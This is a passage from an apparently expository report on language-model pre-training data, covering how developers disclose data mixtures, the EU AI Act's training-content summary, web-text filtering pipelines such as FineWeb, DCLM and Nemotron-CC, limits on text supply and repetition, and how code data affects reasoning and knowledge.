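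Motif 3 also shows why token totals from different companies are hard to compare. Its tokenizer can treat a common phrase of several words as one token, so it produces fewer tokens from the same text. The company reports a total of 12.5 trillion tokens, but estimates that the same corpus would come to more than 15 trillion with other tokenizers. A difference of a fifth between two models' totals may therefore come entirely from their tokenizers.

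Images also make the totals harder to compare. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, developed Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier K2 model on about 15 trillion more tokens, some of which represent images. Code or web text therefore makes up a smaller share of this total than of the text alone. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of tokens between images and text. It found that adding a small proportion of images early worked better than the common practice of adding a large proportion late.

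Complete disclosure is still possible. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists every source in each of the model's three training phases, with its size, number of epochs, resulting token count and share of the phase. The tables also include sources that the developers considered but left out. Outsiders can use such tables to regroup the data, for example by counting rephrased web pages as synthetic text. The totals are approximate because the developers took the sizes from published dataset descriptions, whose token counts may come from different tokenizers.

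### What closed and open-weight developers withhold

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training methods or how it had constructed the dataset, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues had published the size, weight and number of epochs of every source in GPT-3's training data.

Competition is a plausible reason for withholding a data mixture, because other developers could use published mixture weights without repeating the expensive experiments behind them. Legal risk probably matters too. When a group of authors sued Meta over copyright in 2023, they cited the list of book sources in the LLaMA paper. Such a case is harder to bring against a developer that publishes nothing about its books.

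A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its data recipe. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 and described the training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on STEM, coding and general knowledge. This is a little more than it had disclosed for GPT-4, and it indicates what OpenAI wanted the models to be good at. But the description would fit Llama 3's mixture, half of which was general knowledge, as well as Beam's.

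Missing information about training data makes it harder for researchers to relate a model's behaviour to its data. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models combine pieces of words, summarises what is public about the data of six open-weight models. Shares were available for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Falcon. Google named web documents, code and science articles as sources for Gemma 2 but did not publish the proportions, which it had chosen through experiments. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba gave a total of 18 trillion tokens and said it had used an earlier Qwen model to help balance the subjects. Cohere's report on Aya Expanse did not discuss the pre-training mixture.

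Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, classify data by how the company obtained it. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The card gives no percentages, and because any of these categories could include code, science or ordinary prose, percentages would not be comparable with the shares for Olmo 3 or Beam. Google's cards for its Gemini models name kinds of content, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video, but also give no amounts.

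Moonshot disclosed less about the training of Kimi K3 than about that of Kimi K2. For *Kimi K2* (2025), it reported 15.5 trillion training tokens and divided the corpus into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but did not publish the shares. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, it promised a technical report with more details of the training. A Chinese guide to that report, 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, notes that Moonshot disclosed neither the total number of training tokens nor the hours of computing. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its platform, adds that Moonshot's model card does not identify the datasets or explain how the company collected and labelled them.

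In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reports that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and credits a new architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". Other developers can study the architecture because Moonshot published the weights and a description of the design. They have no comparable way to study the data, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from it.

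The same uncertainty applies to later models that build on K3. According to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 without repeating pre-training. It instead used more compute for post-training, especially reinforcement learning across several hundred fields. The improvements in K3.1 Pro are therefore not evidence of a better pre-training mixture.

### The European Union's public summary

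The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers all stages of training, not only pre-training.

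Developers first describe the model and the general types of content in its training data. They then name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private data, collected data from their users or trained on text from other models. For web pages they collected themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They also explain how they respected copyright owners' objections to the use of their work and how they removed illegal content.

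A completed summary can therefore show which sites and public datasets a developer used, information that many companies had stopped disclosing. It can also show whether the developer used synthetic text and which models produced it. This could help copyright holders and researchers who study closed models. If a developer lists a public dataset, researchers can at least inspect text that the model may have learned from.

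The template was not designed to reveal the data mixture, however. Developers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, with 5.5 trillion in its larger model's first stage, would fall in the middle range, and Llama 3 and Beam in the highest. The template does not cover the number of tokens from each source, sampling weights or epochs. Two companies could use the same sources, one with 7% code and the other with 35%, and publish almost identical summaries.

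### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Researchers have looked for traces of the training data in the public parts of a model, such as its tokenizer. Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text. This produces an ordered list of merges. Because each merged pair was the most common at that step, the list contains information about the mix of languages and code in the sample.

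*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) presents a way to recover that mix. The researchers collect example text for each category, such as English, Chinese or Python, and count how often each pair occurs in it at every step. They then search for the set of shares that best explains the order of the merges. If the shares are right, this should hold at every step for the pair that was merged and for any other pair:

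sum over categories *i* of (share of *i* × frequency of the merged pair in *i*) ≥ sum over categories *i* of (share of *i* × frequency of the other pair in *i*)

Each merge rules out some combinations of shares, so tens of thousands of merges can narrow the possibilities considerably. The researchers' examples differ from the real samples, so the method allows small violations of these constraints and chooses the shares that require the fewest corrections.

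The first LLaMA is a useful test of the method because Meta had published its data mixture. The method correctly identified a tokenizer built mainly on the languages Meta had named, which together with code made up an estimated 95.7% of the sample. But its estimates for types of source, such as web pages, books or code, were very different from Meta's published figures. Meta may have built the tokenizer on a different mixture from the one it used to train the model, or English web pages and English books may contain so many of the same common pairs that they are hard to tell apart.

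The text used to train a tokenizer can differ widely from the model's pre-training data, as Llama 3 shows. Meta reused the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The text behind the added merges was an estimated 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code, while the model's training data was 8% multilingual and 17% code. Meta probably chose the added text to improve the tokenizer's coverage of languages other than English. A closed model's tokenizer can therefore show which languages its developer wanted to handle efficiently, but it is weak evidence of the shares used in pre-training.

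Another way to estimate a model's data mix is to compare its losses with those of a reference model, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-3. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model like Kimi K3. It is much harder with most closed models, because their developers do not let users see the probability of every token in a text they choose. The results would also be difficult to convert into shares, because a low loss on code could come from a large amount of code, several passes over a small amount, or a larger model.

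Benchmark scores are even less direct evidence, since they also reflect post-training. If a closed model writes excellent software, its developer almost certainly used a lot of code somewhere in training, but may have used it throughout pre-training, mostly in the final stages, or heavily in reinforcement learning.

As a result, outside researchers test many of their ideas on a few open recipes. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pre-training. They needed mixtures with a documented composition, so they chose C4, which is entirely web text, and the first-stage mixtures of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Marin. The warm-up improved test scores in most combinations of mixture and model size, but with Olmo 3's data it lowered the average score by 0.5 points for one-billion-parameter models and made no difference for three-billion-parameter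 models.

In further experiments, increasing the amount of mathematics thirteenfold did not change the benefit of the warm-up, but removing web text from the mixture largely eliminated it. Some findings about training thus depend on how much of the data is web text. All four published mixtures the researchers used were at least 76.9% web text, nearly twice the share that Reflection reports for Beam. If the leading closed models have a share closer to Beam's, results from the open recipes may not always apply to them, and only the companies have the figures to check.

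## How web text is filtered and why its supply is limited

General web text is still the largest category in most published recipes. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Developers now mostly look for pages that teach or explain something, and some use a language model to rewrite part of what they find. Too little text passes the strictest filters to fill current training runs, so developers have to loosen the filters, repeat the best pages, or add synthetic text.

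### From web page to clean text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a modern pipeline in unusual detail. The team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. To test each step, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data and compared them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

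| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, removal of adult sites, English only, basic quality rules | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

**Text extraction.** Common Crawl supplies each page both as HTML, the code behind the page, and as ready-made text. The ready-made text contains a lot of menus and boilerplate, so Penedo and colleagues extracted text from the HTML with a program called trafilatura. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the extraction method in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a benchmark in which researchers build datasets from the same pool of pages and train models on them in the same way. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, models scored 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text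 and 24.5 when trained on text extracted with trafilatura. Models trained on text from resiliparse, an extractor that ran eight times faster than trafilatura, scored 24.1.

**Language identification.** A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and FineWeb's developers kept pages that scored at least 0.65. This step alone can remove most of the crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that an English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample of Common Crawl.

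**Deduplication.** FineWeb's developers used MinHash, as OpenAI had for GPT-3. They reduced each page to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. If *s* is the proportion of five-word sequences that two pages have in common, then:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Pages with 75% overlap have a 77% chance of matching, while pages with 50% overlap have a chance of only 5%.

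Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them did little better than models trained without deduplication. To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the text that remained, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and reappear in later crawls, so removing every repeated page from the older snapshots mostly leaves junk. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked better but left many copies of the same pages.

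**Rule-based filters.** The next rules remove pages with signs of poor text. Penedo and colleagues took several from C4 and added three that remove pages with too few lines ending in punctuation, too much repeated text or too many very short lines. These three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about one percentage point. One of the C4 rules discards any page containing a curly bracket. Many programming languages use curly brackets, so this rule removes programming tutorials along with broken web code. Losses of this kind led Reflection to process technical pages separately for Beam.

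### Classifiers that choose the best pages

The last step in the table removes over 90% of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken a great deal of computing, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the scores and kept pages rated 3 or higher. Running the small model over FineWeb still took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors.

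After training on 350 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The classifier also shifted the data towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting social media and ordinary web pages. This kind of filtering makes web text more like the academic sources that developers used to add separately. FineWeb-Edu was still in use in 2026, when *EngGPT2* listed its pages from crawls between 2021 and 2025 among an open model's training data.

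Li and colleagues got their best results for DCLM with a simpler classifier, which relies on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 good documents from the same number of random web pages. The good documents were instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. Keeping 15% or 20% gave worse models.

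The same tests included OpenAI's earlier approach, with reference texts like those for GPT-3 serving as the examples of good documents. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting selection scored 37.5 on the benchmark's main scale, compared with 41.0 for models trained on the new classifier's selection. On MMLU, the first group scored 24.4%, about what guessing achieves, and the second scored 29.2%.

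The finished DCLM dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the 240 trillion in the raw pool. OpenAI kept a similar share of its crawl for GPT-3, little more than 1% by file size, so developers have since changed which pages they keep much more than the share they keep.

Better filtering has also made some curated sources less useful. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with the sources that Meta had used for LLaMA, such as books, Wikipedia and GitHub. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 when it came from DCLM. The score came mostly from tests of general language ability, and models trained on DCLM alone did less well on code and mathematics. Li and colleagues therefore added code and mathematical data for a larger run of 2.6 trillion tokens. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the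 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

Comparisons of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM have produced conflicting results. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens of each and got 37.3% on MMLU for FineWeb-Edu and 50.8% for DCLM. But in *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small Hugging Face model, FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on two common-sense tests. The developers used a 60/40 mix, which kept most of the advantages of both.

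### Nemotron-CC: more classifiers and rewritten pages

Nvidia's researchers wanted to keep more text without lowering its quality. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one snapshot and found that they agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one of them rated highly. A developer who relies on a single classifier therefore discards many pages that another would keep.

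Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own, which they trained in the same way as FineWeb-Edu's but on scores from other language models. They ranked all the pages by each classifier's score and divided each ranking into 20 groups of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score was the highest of its three group numbers. To measure how useful each group was, they continued training a partly trained model on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group. They used the results to sort the groups into five quality levels. The highest level contains 553 billion tokens, or 12.6% of the total.

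They also changed two earlier steps. They extracted text with jusText, which gave them 28.6% more high-quality tokens than trafilatura. The usual rule-based filters removed 18% of those tokens, so the researchers applied the rules only to lower-rated pages. In a test that rated pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, this raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5 and hardly changed the average on other tests.

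The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens. About 4.4 trillion come from original pages, with duplicates removed across the whole collection. A 12-billion-parameter model produced the other 1.9 trillion by rewriting existing text. To remove errors and clutter, it turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion in the style of Wikipedia. It also turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality text into more than 1.5 trillion in five formats, including summaries, lists of facts and about 500 billion tokens of questions and answers. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate.

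The datasets were compared by training eight-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The dataset being tested supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest was the same mixture of code, books, papers and other text for every model.

| Dataset | Unique original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
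| Nemotron-CC, complete | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 trillion, plus 0.5 trillion synthetic | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The complete dataset was about as good as DCLM but had over four times as much unique text. A model trained on the high-quality part scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. Rewriting may account for only a small part of this gain, because when Su and colleagues replaced four of eight repetitions of high-quality pages with rewritten text in a separate comparison, MMLU rose by 0.2 points and the average score by 0.9.

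The table also suggests that duplicates explain some of FineWeb-Edu's poor result. When the researchers applied each classifier to the same 13 snapshots, training on the text FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected gave an MMLU score of 55.4, and training on DCLM's selection gave 56.0. That gap is much smaller than the one between the two published datasets.

Nvidia then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Averaged over ten tests, the difference was only half a point.

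### How much usable text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the world's supply of public text and updated their figures in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate by the research institute Epoch AI for the size of the indexed web was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Its researchers judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, and that training on this text repeatedly could increase its effective amount up to fivefold. With these adjustments, the institute's summary, *Will we run out of data?*, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have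 used all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Researchers forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and papers. They later raised the estimate when other work showed that carefully filtered web text could match those sources and that models could learn from the same text more than once.

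An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is still far more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. But the estimate includes the benefit of repetition and assumes much looser filtering than DCLM's. DCLM's filtering leaves about 1 trillion unique tokens from the English pages in roughly ten years of Common Crawl, whereas Beam trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens of general web text. Developers therefore ran short of strictly filtered text well before they could run out of text altogether. The supply of web text is also growing more slowly than the compute used for pre-training, by 3% a year while compute quadruples, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

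### How often developers can repeat text

The usual guideline of four epochs comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model saw 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. From all the runs, the researchers derived a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

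effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. Training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on about 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much. More repetition can never raise this above 16 times the size of the dataset.

Official epoch counts can greatly understate repetition. Only about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, so one epoch includes the average passage nearly four times. Four epochs would include it about 15 times, although near-copies are not quite the same as exact repeats.

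The number of useful epochs may also depend on text quality. *MiniMax-01* (2025) found that low-quality text became clearly less useful after two epochs, while high-quality text was still useful for up to four. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating DCLM and repeating the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb had similar effects on loss on C4.

For languages with less text than English, strict filtering can be worthwhile even when it means training on the same text more times. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) applied filters of different strictness to 500 million German web documents. Training repeatedly on the best pages gave better models than a single pass over a larger, less filtered set, and the advantage remained after seven epochs.

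Work since 2025 has revised the four-epoch guideline in both directions. Kim and colleagues showed that changes to training can make many more epochs useful. On a dataset of only 200 million tokens, the loss eventually rose under ordinary training, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling the model's parameters towards zero. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and the best number of epochs was between 8 and 16. They also trained several models and averaged their predictions. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods.

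These gains take a lot of compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best results may require so many sequential training steps that a run would take impractically long. Its models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the best settings for large models remain uncertain.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, seem to tolerate less repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The smallest dense models could train on the same data eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters got worse from four repetitions. The mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on fresh text but worse at 32 repetitions. Randomly switching off parts of the network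 during training reduced the problem. Many large models now use the mixture-of-experts design, so four epochs may be closer to their limit than to a safe default. However, the largest models tested had 8.5 billion parameters in total, and the damage was smaller in some mixtures where only one source was repeated.

### Whether large models need strict filters

If repetition becomes harmful, a developer with enough compute may do better to accept more low-quality pages. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over DCLM's strictly filtered pages, and thought something in between would probably be best.

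Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes for many epochs. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, presumably because learning which words occur together is still useful.

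Filtering is still useful for current models despite this result. The researchers repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the whole 240-trillion-token pool. They predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of training compute. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pre-training runs. The prediction extends far beyond the experiments, which used only dense models and no synthetic data. Still, the experiments suggest that the best filter removes less text as compute grows.

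Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much better data and better models had each contributed to recent progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (architecture and training settings) and a public dataset, then trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOPs. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because the models had been trained on different text.

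At the largest compute budget, improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose developers used a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model's performance.

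The experiment is good evidence that filtering helps small models, but it hardly tests the effects of scarcity. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset has that many tokens without repetition. The gain might be smaller on other tasks, because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, a kind of test that developers have used to choose their filters.

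Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. Poor text takes up capacity that small models need for better text. Large models may learn from poor text without losing much, and they train on so many tokens that strict filtering could force developers to repeat the data dozens of times. The experiment probably also understates the value of improvements in the models, since many of these made it possible to train much larger models, a benefit that a comparison of small models cannot measure.

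They add that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far, and that progress in pre-training would slow if synthetic data could not usefully extend it. They did not test this, and say they have no particular reason to expect a slowdown.

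## Code: where it comes from and what it adds

Developers usually collect code separately from web text, mostly from public software repositories. A model needs code in its training data to write programs well. Many developers also believe that code improves reasoning about other subjects, but the evidence is mixed. A moderate share of code seems to improve some kinds of reasoning a little, but it often makes models worse at recalling facts and at some language tasks.

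### How developers build a code corpus

The BigCode project, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built a code dataset called The Stack v2 to train its StarCoder 2 coding models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail. The project started with the latest version of the main branch of every GitHub repository in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code.

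BigCode then had to determine which files it could use. An archive of GitHub activity listed no licence for about 97% of the repositories, so BigCode searched the repositories for licence texts and applied each to the files it covered. It kept files with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and files with no licence. It excluded code under commercial licences and under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute a modified version to share it on the same terms. Including unlicensed files is debatable, since such code normally remains under its author's copyright. Authors could ask BigCode to remove their work, and 91 users and organisations did. For Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues used only permissively licensed source files.

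Repositories contain program-generated files and data as well as code written by people. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines, very long lines or few letters, and files marked near the top as program-generated. Volunteers also inspected about 1,000 file types and rejected 130. For 32 popular languages, filtering and limits on the largest languages reduced the deduplicated text from 6,457 to 1,923 gigabytes, with about half of the reduction in HTML. Kojic and colleagues also checked whether each file could be parsed as a valid program.

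Programmers often copy files from one project to another, so deduplication matters for code as well as for web pages. Both teams used MinHash to compare whole files. Removing individual files can leave a project incomplete, so when BigCode found several copies, it kept the one from the repository with the most stars and forks, two measures of popularity on GitHub. Removing near-copies eliminated 78% of the notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site.

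The table shows the data for the largest StarCoder 2 model, which has 15 billion parameters.

| Source | Unique tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in 619 languages | 775.5 billion | 84.9% |
| Notebooks | 32.7 billion | 3.6% |
| arXiv papers | 30.3 billion | 3.3% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 billion | 2.1% |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.4 billion | 1.6% |
| Issues | 11.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 billion | 1.1% |
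| Wikipedia, documentation and other small sources | 19.5 billion | 2.1% |

Pull requests show how programmers change code, while source files mostly show the finished version. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits (saved sets of changes) into a project. BigCode's examples include the description, the lines before and after each change, and the reviewers' comments. The team kept 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests, after excluding those that came from bots, were too long, or had been neither approved nor merged. Issues are discussions of bugs and requested features. Notebooks combine explanations, code and its output, so a model can learn how the three relate.

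Developers also have to decide which files to put next to each other. For the first StarCoder, BigCode joined random files into training sequences. For StarCoder 2, it kept each repository's files together, in random order, so that the model could learn how the parts of a project relate to each other. But most of the training used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so only small projects would have fit into one.

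Ordinary training teaches a model to continue code from left to right, but programmers often want to insert something into the middle of a file. To prepare a model for this, developers use fill-in-the-middle training, in which they cut a file at two random points and move the middle part to the end, with markers to show where each part belongs. In a ten-line function, for example, the model might read lines 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, then predict lines 5 to 7. Lozhkov and colleagues selected half of the repositories and rearranged half of the files in them, or about a quarter of all files.

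JetBrains makes code editors, so it needed Mellum 2 to complete code at the cursor. To teach the model to fill gaps, Kojic and colleagues rearranged half of all documents in the first phase of training, including ordinary prose. They rearranged only 10% in the second phase. In the third, they rearranged half of the examples but used only source files. In later training on long documents, they placed related files from the same repository before the file with the gap.

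Code made up 23% of Mellum 2's first phase, 42% of the second and 59% of the third. Weighting these shares by the length of each phase gives about 3.6 trillion code tokens, or 34% of the 10.65 trillion in the run. Source files from repositories supplied only about 958 billion tokens, or 9% of the run, even counting all three passes over them. The rest of the code category consists of web pages containing code, synthetic datasets, and material derived from real code, such as summaries, tests and translations between programming languages. Beam has almost the same share of code, but most of it comes from repositories.

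### From specialist models to general ones

OpenAI presented Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, in 2021. Meta later made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, and BigCode released the first StarCoder in 2023.

In 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot speculated that training on code was partly responsible for the improvement between the first and second series of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), they pointed especially to complex reasoning, working through problems step by step, and keeping track of distant parts of a text. They inferred this from finished models, and other changes between the two series could also explain the improvement.

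Code now usually makes up 10 to 30% of the pre-training data for general models, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, some coding models have become more general. The first Mellum only completed code inside an editor, but Mellum 2 also answers questions, uses tools and works as an agent. About a third of its pre-training data was code, whereas source files alone made up 85% of the dataset for the largest StarCoder 2. The difference between general and coding models is therefore less clear than when Codex appeared.

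### How code affects reasoning and knowledge

Finished models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what code adds. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere with different amounts and kinds of code. The models had 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. The text came from a public corpus of web pages, books, papers and Wikipedia, with GitHub and Stack Exchange removed. Most of the code came from the first version of The Stack.

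They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, two of factual knowledge and two of Python programming. To find the best share of code, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% code.

Language reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the score with no code. They stayed fairly steady until code reached 75%, then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning than the one trained only on text. Factual knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores were zero with no code and rose steadily as its share increased. The score differences are relative changes, not percentage points.

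The order of the data also mattered. In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained models of the same size on 400 billion tokens each. For two of the models, the data included a large amount of code in the first half of training, then was mostly text with only 10% code in the second.

| First half | Second half | Code in the whole run | Language reasoning, compared with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
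| 50% code | 50% code | 50% | +3.2% |
| 50% code | 10% code | 30% | +8.2% |
| 100% code | 10% code | 55% | +8.8% |

The table counts markup languages such as HTML as code. Both models that finished training on mostly text scored higher on reasoning than the one trained on 50% code throughout, although one had seen less code overall and the other slightly more. The second-row model also scored about 4% higher on factual knowledge than the text-only model, so code did not always reduce knowledge. The model trained on 50% code throughout scored highest on programming, about 47% above the second-row model and 55% above the third-row model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the models that finished on text again scored higher on reasoning and lower on programming than the one trained on equal amounts of code and text throughout.

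The researchers also had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended questions that did not involve programming. Two of the recipes with code each beat the text-only model more often than they lost to it, by 6.6 percentage points. In a final training phase of 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, a mixture with 20% code improved language reasoning by 3.6%, factual knowledge by 10.1% and programming by 20%. The same phase without code improved only factual knowledge, by 3.1%.

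Two larger figures from the paper, gains of 9% in reasoning and 44.9% in programming, come from models trained only on code. In one of these, the researchers replaced 10% of the code from GitHub with synthetic Python problems that had passed formal verification. The gains therefore measure the value of better code over ordinary code, not the effect of adding code to text. The researchers had only 3.2 billion tokens of the synthetic code, so they had to repeat it about six times to fill 10% of a 200-billion-token run. When they added it to the first half of a run that finished on text, reasoning improved by only about 2%, while programming still improved by 35% or 41% (the paper gives both figures).

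### Other experiments and their mixed results

The earlier *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit. A 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on code and text did better on most reasoning tasks than two models trained only on text. But Petty and colleagues point out that the model trained on code had seen about 42 billion tokens, compared with about 26.5 billion for the text-only models. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

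Petty and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. They trained 374-million-parameter models on C4 web pages and code from the Pile. In one set of runs, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the other, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added code, up to half of the total. They also trained text-only models to match the length of these runs.

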